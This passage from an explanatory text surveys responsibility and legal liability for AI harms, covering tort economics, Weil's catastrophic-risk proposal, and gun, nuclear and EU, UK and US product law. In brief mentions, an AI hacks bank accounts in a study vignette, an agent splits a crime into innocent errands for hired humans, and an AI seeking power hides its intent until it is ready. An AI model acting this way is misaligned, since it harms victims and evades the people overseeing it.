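If many people each contributed a little to the harm done by a tool without intelligence, it is hard to blame any one of them. In 1980 the American political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a decision that it can be hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Boeing and Knight had the same problem, because several employees at each company contributed to the failure.

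Thompson didn't think responsibility had to shrink as the number of people grew, and some arithmetic supports him. Suppose three inspectors work independently and each catches 90 per cent of faults. All three miss the same fault with a probability of

0.1³ = 1 in 1,000

Now suppose each relaxes because the other two are checking, and catches only half. All three then miss it with a probability of

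0.5³ = 1 in 8

which is worse than one careful inspector working alone. Each can point to two colleagues who also missed the fault, but that is no excuse for relaxing. A manager who added inspectors without finding out how they worked would share the blame.

AI agents can hire people who don't know what they are contributing to. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands. One agent posted a listing for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona. An agent with a lawful goal could also split a crime into errands that look just as innocent. The person who gave it the goal would not have intended a crime, the people running the errands would not have known about one, and the agent has no guilty mind in law. Krook would make users and errand-runners strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge,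 and developers strictly liable for harm to the public. The rule for developers is easier to defend because they can study thousands of jobs, while an errand-runner sees only one.

### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to an accident, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice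 at flying by hand in such conditions.

The idea can excuse too much, because some operators are careless. It applies best when the operator lacked the information, time or training to do better. The 737 MAX pilots lacked at least information and time, while the Uber driver in Tempe could have watched the road.

Companies can also create a crumple zone on paper by saying that a person makes the final decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that allegedly denied care that doctors had approved. The lawsuit claims that the company knew the program was wrong 90 per cent of the time and relied on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the program was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. If so, much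 depends on whether those reviewers had the time and authority to overrule it. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest criticises laws that require human oversight because they ensure that somebody is present but not that the person can do the job.

### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a 2026 framework for assigning responsibility beyond the nearest operator. It divides an AI system's life cycle into five layers of human choice, as The Brighter Side of News describes in *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. The last column applies the framework to an imaginary chatbot that tells a patient to take a dangerous dose.

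| Layer | What people choose | What might have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should achieve | The maker rewarded answers that patients liked |
| Training | Data, design and feedback | The data included bad advice from web forums |
| Deployment | Audience, permissions and safeguards | A clinic offered it to patients with no pharmacist checking |
| Instructions | What the user asks for | The patient typed in the wrong weight |
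| Ongoing care | Monitoring and repair | The maker ignored earlier complaints |

At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm that a reasonable alternative could have reduced, and how to divide the responsibility. A person is not liable just for being somewhere in the chain. The patient's typing error would not excuse a maker who had ignored complaints about such errors.

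The framework is more useful for identifying who is responsible than for dividing responsibility among them. Hilbert leaves the division to existing legal rules and doesn't claim to calculate percentages. He identifies four practical difficulties: several companies may have contributed to one injury, the evidence may be inside a system that outsiders can't examine, later changes may remove the original safeguards, and lawsuits take years while the system keeps running. To address the problem of inaccessible evidence, he proposes that when foreseeable harm occurs, a court could presume that the company was careless unless it shows otherwise. That would be a large change, and it seems fair where the company holds nearly all the records, but it would be harsh on a small developer who had been careful without writing everything down.

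### What experts and the public think

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an expert could predict one without predicting mass death. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for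 AI with dangerous capabilities. The experts still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance if organisations took practical precautions.

The survey's probabilities are averages of personal judgements. Its answers about responsibility also need careful interpretation, because the survey combined who can deal with a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Governments can use these answers to decide where to direct duties, but not to establish who would deserve blame after a particular accident. The more useful finding is the mismatch between who can prevent a harm and who suffers it. Developers who can prevent a harm have too little reason to do so if it falls mainly on other people.

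María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado studied how ordinary people judge an accident after it happens. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), they recruited people in Britain and the United States to read a short story online in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI hacks into bank accounts. Readers then rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each caused the harm and how much each was to blame. In the first study, 50 people gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the harm and 78 for blame, and gave the user 42 and 45.

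A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What the AI chose | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the user ordered the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Readers' judgments of the AI as a cause changed most when it chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference, even though in that version it was seeking power. Readers evidently treated an AI under orders as close to a tool and held the person giving the orders responsible. They also gave about 50 points of blame to a user who had asked for nothing illegal, which suggests that many people think it careless to give an AI such an open-ended task.

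In a further study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, and people judged the human to be more of a cause even when the two did the same thing. When the story included a developer, people rated the developer as a strong cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. Drawing attention to the developer may therefore protect the user from being blamed for failures they had little control over.

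The ratings show how jurors might react to one invented story, not who deserves blame. An AI can't pay compensation, so a company could benefit if jurors directed their anger at its software. California has limited defendants' ability to blame the software. Since January 2026, they may not argue that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

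### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists would ask what each party does next if it expects to pay. The best-known formula comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was on board. The American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. He reasoned that a person is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the size of the loss. If a guard costs $50 and prevents a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 injury, leaving it off is careless, because the expected loss is $100. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare the cost with the reduction in expected loss.

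Suppose an accident with a tool costs the user 100. Taking care would cost the maker 3 and the user 2. The user can't tell whether the maker has taken care.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Maker only | 3 | 4% | 4 | 7 |
| User only | 2 | 6% | 6 | 8 |
| Both | 5 | 1% | 1 | 6 |

Society does best when both take care. Whether they do depends on the rule:

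- If the maker is never liable, it takes no care, because customers can't see care and so won't pay extra for it. The user takes care, since that brings his own cost down from 10 to 8. The total is 8.
- Under strict liability without defences, the maker pays for every accident, so it takes care and brings its cost down from 10 to 7. The user has no financial reason to spend 2, because he gets full compensation anyway. The total is 7.
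- Under strict liability with a defence of user carelessness, a careless user gets nothing. He spends 2 to avoid an expected loss of at least 4. The maker then pays 3 + 1 = 4 if it takes care and 6 if it doesn't, so it takes care too. The total is 6.

A negligence rule can also achieve a total cost of 6 if a court can tell whether the maker took care. The maker spends 3 to avoid liability, and the user, who now bears the remaining harm, spends 2 to reduce it from 4 to 1. Strict liability is more useful when the maker's care is hard to prove.

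Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. If only one party in the example will take care, it should be the maker. Although the maker's care costs 3 and the user's only 2, the total is 7 when the maker takes care and 8 when the user does. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) similarly advises policymakers to identify the harm and the actor best positioned to prevent it.

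The defence of user carelessness works only if users can be careful. The drivers in Trent Victor's test-track study watched the road and still trusted the car too much. If people can't stay alert however much they stand to lose, the defence applies to almost every accident. The maker then pays nothing and takes no care, and the total rises to 10, the worst result in the table. So a court should find out what ordinary users can manage before it lets a maker use their mistakes as a defence. The example also leaves out bystanders such as Naibel Benavides Leon, who are harmed by a tool they weren't using.

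### When the maker cannot pay

These results assume that the maker can afford the damages. Suppose it owns only 20, and keep the defence of user carelessness, so that the user takes care. A careful maker now expects to pay

3 + 1% × 20 = 3.2

and a careless one

6% × 20 = 1.2

The maker takes no care, and the total returns to 8, as if there were no liability. Care is worthwhile only if the maker has assets of at least 60, the value of A at which 3 + 1% × A = 6% × A. Economists call a party that can't pay what it owes "judgment-proof". A maker with assets of 20 goes bankrupt whether it has done 20 of harm or 20,000, so the threat of a larger award has no effect on it.

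Liability therefore weakens as the possible harm grows, which is the opposite of what we would want. Knight Capital could lose hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money, but no company could pay for an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. Human extinction would leave no courts and nobody to sue. A company that cares only about profit would treat either disaster as costing it no more than the company is worth.

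In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that compensation would be impossible. He proposes making companies pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages after smaller accidents that came close to being much worse.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $500 million runs a system with a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident costing $10 million. The system also has a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The company could never pay $9.5 billion of that. To make it take the missing amount into account, a court would add to the damages for each small accident

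0.1% × $9,500 million ÷ 10% = $95 million

The company would then expect to pay $11 million a year, the full expected harm of its system. Under ordinary liability it would expect to pay only $1.5 million.

Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance, according to the announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026). The required cover would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. In the earlier example, insurance for the full 100 could make the maker careful again, but only if the insurer checked the maker's precautions and charged more when they were missing. Otherwise, the maker would have no reason to spend the 3.

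He prefers strict liability partly because courts consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, he writes that if someone runs over a pedestrian in a large car, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A company might likewise follow every accepted precaution while training a system that it shouldn't have trained at all. Strict liability would make the company weigh the risk of the whole project.

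### Objections to Weil's proposal

Weil's proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first. Weil accepts that the prospect of liability probably won't do enough to deter a disaster that comes without near misses. This is a serious limit, since an AI planning to take power would have good reason to behave well until it was ready.

Companies might also prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. Suppose the company above finds a cheap way to cut small accidents from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the risk of disaster stays the same. Its expected payments fall from $11 million to about $1.6 million, though most of the danger remains. A court could make up the difference by raising the punitive damages to $950 million, but the company doesn't have that much. Weil agrees that this is a problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his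 summary of the proposal. He would award the largest damages for accidents whose prevention would also have made a disaster less likely. The principle is right, but to apply it a jury would need to know what causes a disaster that has never happened.

The jury would also have to estimate its probability. Carlsmith, who thought about the question far longer than any jury could, more than doubled his estimate within a year, which would more than double the damages under Weil's formula. American courts limit very large punitive awards, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The $95 million award above would be 9.5 times the compensation, and a slightly higher estimate of the risk would raise it above ten times.

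Heavy penalties for near misses could also encourage companies to hide them. Aviation became safer partly because pilots could report their own mistakes without punishment. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that AI companies document their safety practices throughout development and show them to an independent auditor. Weil's damages would need a similar measure alongside them, because otherwise a company that reported its accidents would pay more than one that concealed them.

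Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024) argues in a reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on other people without paying for them. Liability also gives companies a reason to look for the best precaution, so a regulator needn't know it in advance. But a regulator can stop a dangerous project before anyone gets hurt, which matters more than that advantage when nobody could pay for the harm.

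Courts have not yet settled much of this. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that calls to make AI companies legally responsible have grown since the attacks of July 2026. The lawyers he describes consider liability clear in some cases but expect difficulty where a plaintiff must prove what a company knew or intended.

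## How the law treats guns, nuclear plants and software

An economist would usually put the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Legislators also have other aims, such as protecting an industry or making sure victims get paid, and they have divided the cost very differently for guns, nuclear plants and software.

| | Who bears most of the cost | Reason given | Main criticism |
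|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in the United States | The criminal, or the victim if the criminal can't pay | Makers shouldn't pay for other people's crimes | Makers have too little reason to control who sells their guns |
| Nuclear plants | The operator and its insurers, up to a cap | Victims can count on payment, and companies can afford to build plants | The industry escapes the full cost of the worst accidents |
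| Software in the European Union | The maker of a defective product | Makers know far more about the product than victims do | Vague rules may expose careful makers to too many claims |

### Guns

A person who shoots someone is liable to the victim, but often has no money to pay. In the 1990s American cities began to sue the gun industry instead. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 shops and 4 distributors in 1998, claiming they had created a public nuisance (a wrong that harms a whole community) and added to the city's police and hospital costs. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products.

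The US Congress reasoned that a company shouldn't pay for harm "solely caused" by a criminal if its gun worked as intended. Supporters also feared that one successful suit could destroy the industry. Opponents thought these fears exaggerated, according to the Congressional Research Service. They pointed out that only 57 of the 10 million injury suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved gun companies. But a large city's claim could cost a company more than thousands of ordinary ones, so the small number of suits doesn't show that the fears were exaggerated.

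Senator Dianne Feinstein made a better objection. Under ordinary negligence law, a careless company can be liable even if someone else is liable too. A gun maker that keeps supplying a shop known to sell to traffickers may share the blame with the person who fires the gun, and the word "solely" assumes that it doesn't. The act has exceptions, but they cover only some of these cases:

- Victims can sue someone convicted of transferring a gun in the knowledge that the recipient would use it for a serious crime.
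- They can sue a seller for breaking a safety law, or for handing a gun to someone who the seller should have known was likely to misuse it.
- They can sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.
- People hurt by a badly designed or badly made gun can sue, though generally not if the person who fired it was committing a crime.
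- Buyers can sue over a broken contract or warranty.
- The US attorney general can enforce the federal gun laws.

An earlier version of the bill would also have allowed suits over recklessness or gross negligence, but Congress left that out.

Courts disagree about which laws count as laws on selling or marketing guns. Two federal appeals courts ruled that general public-nuisance laws do not count, but an Indiana court accepted one. In 2019 Connecticut's Supreme Court accepted a law against unfair trade practices. This let families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sue Remington for allegedly advertising its rifle for "waging war and killing human beings". Remington settled for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertising had contributed to the shooting.

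Mexico tried to use the same exception. In 2021 it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor for the cost of dealing with cartel violence, claiming they had aided and abetted illegal gun sales. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025 because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies took part in those sales (SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*).

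Mexico had argued that the companies supplied dealers they knew were breaking the law, failed to control their distribution networks, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to cartels. Justice Elena Kagan replied that helping a crime requires more than failing to prevent it. Mexico had not identified any specific illegal sale that the companies assisted. By Mexico's own account, they sold to rogue dealers on the same terms as to honest ones. The guns with Spanish names and the assault rifles were legal products that many law-abiding people also bought. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes a passage in which Kagan wrote that a manufacturer doesn't become an independent shop's accomplice just by failing to make the shop obey the law.

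Kagan's reasoning about complicity is convincing, but in a negligence case a jury would have asked whether a careful manufacturer would have stopped supplying dealers that had a record of illegal sales. Doing so might cost little and could matter a great deal in Mexico. Federal data from 2017 to 2021 show that the first known buyer still had the gun at the time of the crime in only 0.1 per cent of cases involving American guns recovered there. Nearly all the guns had therefore changed hands, through traffickers, private sales or theft. The 2005 act usually prevents a jury from considering whether the maker could have made these transfers harder.

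Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the ruling doesn't protect companies in every case. A maker that actively helped a dealer with illegal sales could still be liable. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested a stricter rule, under which victims could sue only after a court had separately found the company guilty of, or liable for, the underlying violation, but no other justice joined him. The act remains in force, although members of every Congress since 2013 have introduced bills to repeal all or part of it.

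### Nuclear plants

Congress also protected the nuclear industry, but it required the industry to compensate victims. In the 1950s, companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and a bankrupt company couldn't compensate its neighbours. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the industry has to pay and sets up insurance to cover it. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so it can't avoid paying by showing that it was careful or that a supplier was at fault.

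The money comes in two layers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest equally, up to $165.9 million per reactor including a surcharge. The total available for one accident is therefore

$0.5 billion + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion

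Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and each reactor's owner contributes

$9.5 billion ÷ 95 = $100 million

The careless operator pays the same $100 million per reactor as a careful one. Sharing the cost means victims don't depend on one company staying solvent, but it weakens the careless operator's reason to spend money on safety, though that operator would still lose a very expensive plant. It also gives companies a reason to watch each other, and after Three Mile Island they set up an institute that inspects its members' plants.

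The scheme worked well at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, which some did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance.

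After a much larger accident, compensation could be slow and incomplete. The law limits each reactor's contribution to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If damage exceeded the cap, Congress has promised only to consider further relief. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation at once, has cost more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident would have a limit of $47.8 billion, because each damaged reactor would trigger its own round of contributions. That is about half of Fukushima's cost.

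Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy, while supporters reply that the scheme has cost taxpayers very little. Both can be right, because no large accident has happened, but taxpayers and potential victims still carry a risk that a private insurer would charge for. The government's part is explicit for the smallest reactors, those under 100 megawatts, which may need no more than $74 million of insurance. The government pays for any damage beyond that, up to a total of $560 million.

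Most other countries with nuclear power rely on treaties or similar national laws. The *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963) also puts the cost on the operator, without any need to show fault, and requires insurance. Under the convention, a victim can hold only the operator liable, a rule lawyers call legal channelling, so a claim against the maker of a faulty valve fails even if the valve caused the accident. In the United States, by contrast, a victim can sue the valve's maker under ordinary state law, but the operator's insurance and the industry's fund pay on the maker's behalf, an arrangement called economic channelling.

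Victims may receive the same amount under either rule, but the American one allows a court to examine who was at fault. At Three Mile Island, the company that designed the reactor had failed to pass on warnings about the stuck valve. A court applying the Vienna Convention would have had no reason to consider this failure when deciding who should compensate the neighbours. The operator could recover money from the designer only if their contract expressly allowed it, and from an individual only if that person had caused the accident on purpose. Designers and builders therefore have less to fear from their own mistakes, though an operator can refuse to buy from them or insist on better contract terms.

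The American cap on liability depends on the number of reactors and the amount of insurance available, whereas the Vienna Convention sets a minimum for each country's cap. That minimum is $5 million in the original text, measured in gold at the 1963 price, and roughly $400 million under a 1997 amendment. The amendment also covers the cost of preventive measures, but it is in force for only a minority of the convention's members. If an operator's insurance falls short, the country where the plant stands must pay the difference, up to its own cap. The United States belongs to a separate convention, in force since 2015, which lets it keep economic channelling and adds a modest international fund.

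In 2024 Congress extended through 2065 the government's authority to cover new reactors under the Price-Anderson Act. Such a scheme would be harder to apply to software because anyone can copy a program, so regulators could not count and inspect every copy as they can every reactor.

### Defective software in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Lawmakers chose this rule mainly because they regard liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly, and because makers know much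 more than victims about how a product works.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. The court considers the product's design, its instructions, how people can be expected to use it and how well it resists hackers. A safer later version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The rule on misuse would have helped the plaintiffs in the Tesla case, who argued that the company should have expected drivers to stop paying attention.

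The court also considers whether a product can go on learning after its sale. A manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. This closes much of the gap that Andreas Matthias described, though only for compensation and not for blame. In his example of a galloping robot pet that injures a child, the manufacturer would probably have to pay compensation. But the executive in his other example, who misses a meeting because of a lift that learns, would get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

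**Later updates.** A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The maker counts as controlling the product for as long as it can send updates. If a faulty update causes a smart heater to start a fire three years after its sale, the maker is liable even though the heater was safe when sold. A court may reduce the compensation if the owner carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the fire. A hacker's part in causing the harm doesn't reduce the compensation.

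**Presumptions.** A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- Proving the defect would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

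Courts must make similar presumptions about the causal link. For instance, a patient hurt by an AI-controlled insulin pump wouldn't have to explain how the pump's model works. The company can rebut each presumption with evidence. Martin Hilbert's proposal to presume carelessness has the same purpose.

Anyone who substantially changes a product, outside the original maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into commercial service becomes liable as its manufacturer. A change is substantial if it alters the product's purpose or performance in a way the original maker didn't foresee and adds to the risk. If a company retrained a language tutor to give medical advice and sold it, it would be liable for dangerous advice. It could escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part it hadn't changed. If an AI system changes substantially through its own learning, it counts as a new product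 from that moment, and the usual ten-year limit on claims starts again.

**Open source.** The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage volunteers and researchers. If a car company builds such software into a vehicle, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for the software's defects. A supplier that charges no money for software is still acting commercially if it takes users' personal data in exchange and uses the data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that publishes an AI model free of charge, partly to attract customers to its paid services. Someone harmed by a volunteer's model that no business had built into a product would have no claim under the directive.

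When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. A third party's fault doesn't reduce what the maker owes. Under this rule, if a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the bystanders in Key Largo all of their compensation instead of a third, and could then have sought a contribution from the driver. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the Florida award. It also forbids countries to cap what a maker owes, the opposite of the nuclear rule. It doesn't cover nuclear accidents that fall under the treaties.

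Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for property unless they use it only for work, but they cannot claim for data with any professional use. Merck could not have used the directive to recover its losses from NotPetya, and Hugging Face could not use it after the attack by OpenAI's agents. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that software sold between businesses therefore falls largely outside the directive.

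Makers have a further defence if nobody could have discovered the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. It also couldn't easily claim that nobody knew chatbots invent facts. Countries can remove this defence. Finland plans to do without it, while Germany and Sweden want to keep it, partly to keep insurance prices predictable.

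The law firm Jones Day warns that such differences could lead claimants to shop around for the most favourable court. It also complains that the directive doesn't define "excessive difficulty" or "plausibility", and reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as a reversal of the burden of proof in practice. Sweden's view goes a little too far, because in a technically difficult case the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely.

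Many countries will probably miss the deadline. In early November 2026, only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Another 12 members had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. A victim generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive, so people in the slower countries may have to rely on older rules until their national law changes.

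The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. The directive would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output. It would also have helped with claims for harm that product law leaves out, such as discrimination against a job applicant, and with claims against organisations that use AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's own rules.

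### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for preventing harm, not for compensating those harmed. It imposes the heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and divides these duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than private purposes.

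| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the risks before sale | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Check the quality of the training data | Check that its own input data suits the purpose |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Give the job of oversight to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Make sure the system keeps logs | Keep those logs for at least six months |
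| Monitor the system after sale and correct faults | Stop using it if it seems dangerous, and tell the provider |

The oversight rule makes it harder for a company to blame an untrained employee for harm the employee had little power to prevent, though an employee with authority may still be too busy to use it.

A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, changes it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must give the employer the information it needs to meet those duties, unless the maker had clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system. Giving the employer these duties seems fair when it chose the new use, but few employers could test a large language model as thoroughly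 as the company that trained it.

Companies that break these rules can face fines, but the money doesn't go to the people they harm. The rules can still help an injured person get compensation, because under the new directive a court can presume that a system was defective if its provider broke a safety rule meant to prevent that injury. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, and the first will not apply until December 2027.

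### Britain's proposal

The main British law on defective products dates from 1987, when few people had software that could hurt them. Its strict liability rules usually cover AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, which summarises the view of an expert group of lawyers. A patient injured by a faulty robot could claim under this law without having to prove negligence, but someone injured by the same program on a website would usually have to prove it.

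On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed ending this distinction. Its paper *Product liability* would extend strict liability to software and AI systems however companies supply them. It would also cover the design of social media platforms, which the EU directive doesn't mention in those terms. Like the directive, it includes compensation for lost data, a presumption of defect in exceptionally difficult cases, and clearer rules for substantially modified products.

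None of this is law yet. The public can comment until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. The government will then decide whether to act on them. Meanwhile, Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU directive because of its special trading arrangements with the EU. A person harmed by a faulty app could therefore have a strict liability claim in Belfast but not in Liverpool.

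### American and German courts and the bills in Congress

American courts have had to decide whether product liability law applies to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to its characters, killed himself in February 2024. She argued that the app was defective, partly because it lacked proper age checks. The company replied that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote.

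In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check. It would be much harder to apply if a company had trained a chatbot to be affectionate, because that training is a design choice that affects users only through words.

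The decision is weaker authority than news reports sometimes implied. Conway was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Product law helps less when an AI system says something false about a person or a business, because the usual harm is to reputation or income. German courts have turned to other laws. A doctors' association complained to a Frankfurt court about a medical answer in Google's AI summaries, which appear above its search results. In September 2025 the court refused to ban the answer because it wasn't wrong when read as a whole. But the court accepted that a false summary could break competition law, since Google dominates the search market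 and could unfairly draw readers away from other websites.

A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would establish nationwide that AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would let injured people sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Companies couldn't use terms of service to escape liability.

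Like the EU directive, the bill treats AI as a product and makes those who modify it liable. But it relies more on reasonable care and allows state and federal attorneys general, as well as victims, to sue. It doesn't appear to have reached a vote. The incidents of 2026 prompted more proposals, but Congress has not passed a general law on who pays for harm done by AI. American victims still depend mainly on state law, so a person injured by a chatbot may have a strict liability claim in one state but have to prove negligence in another.
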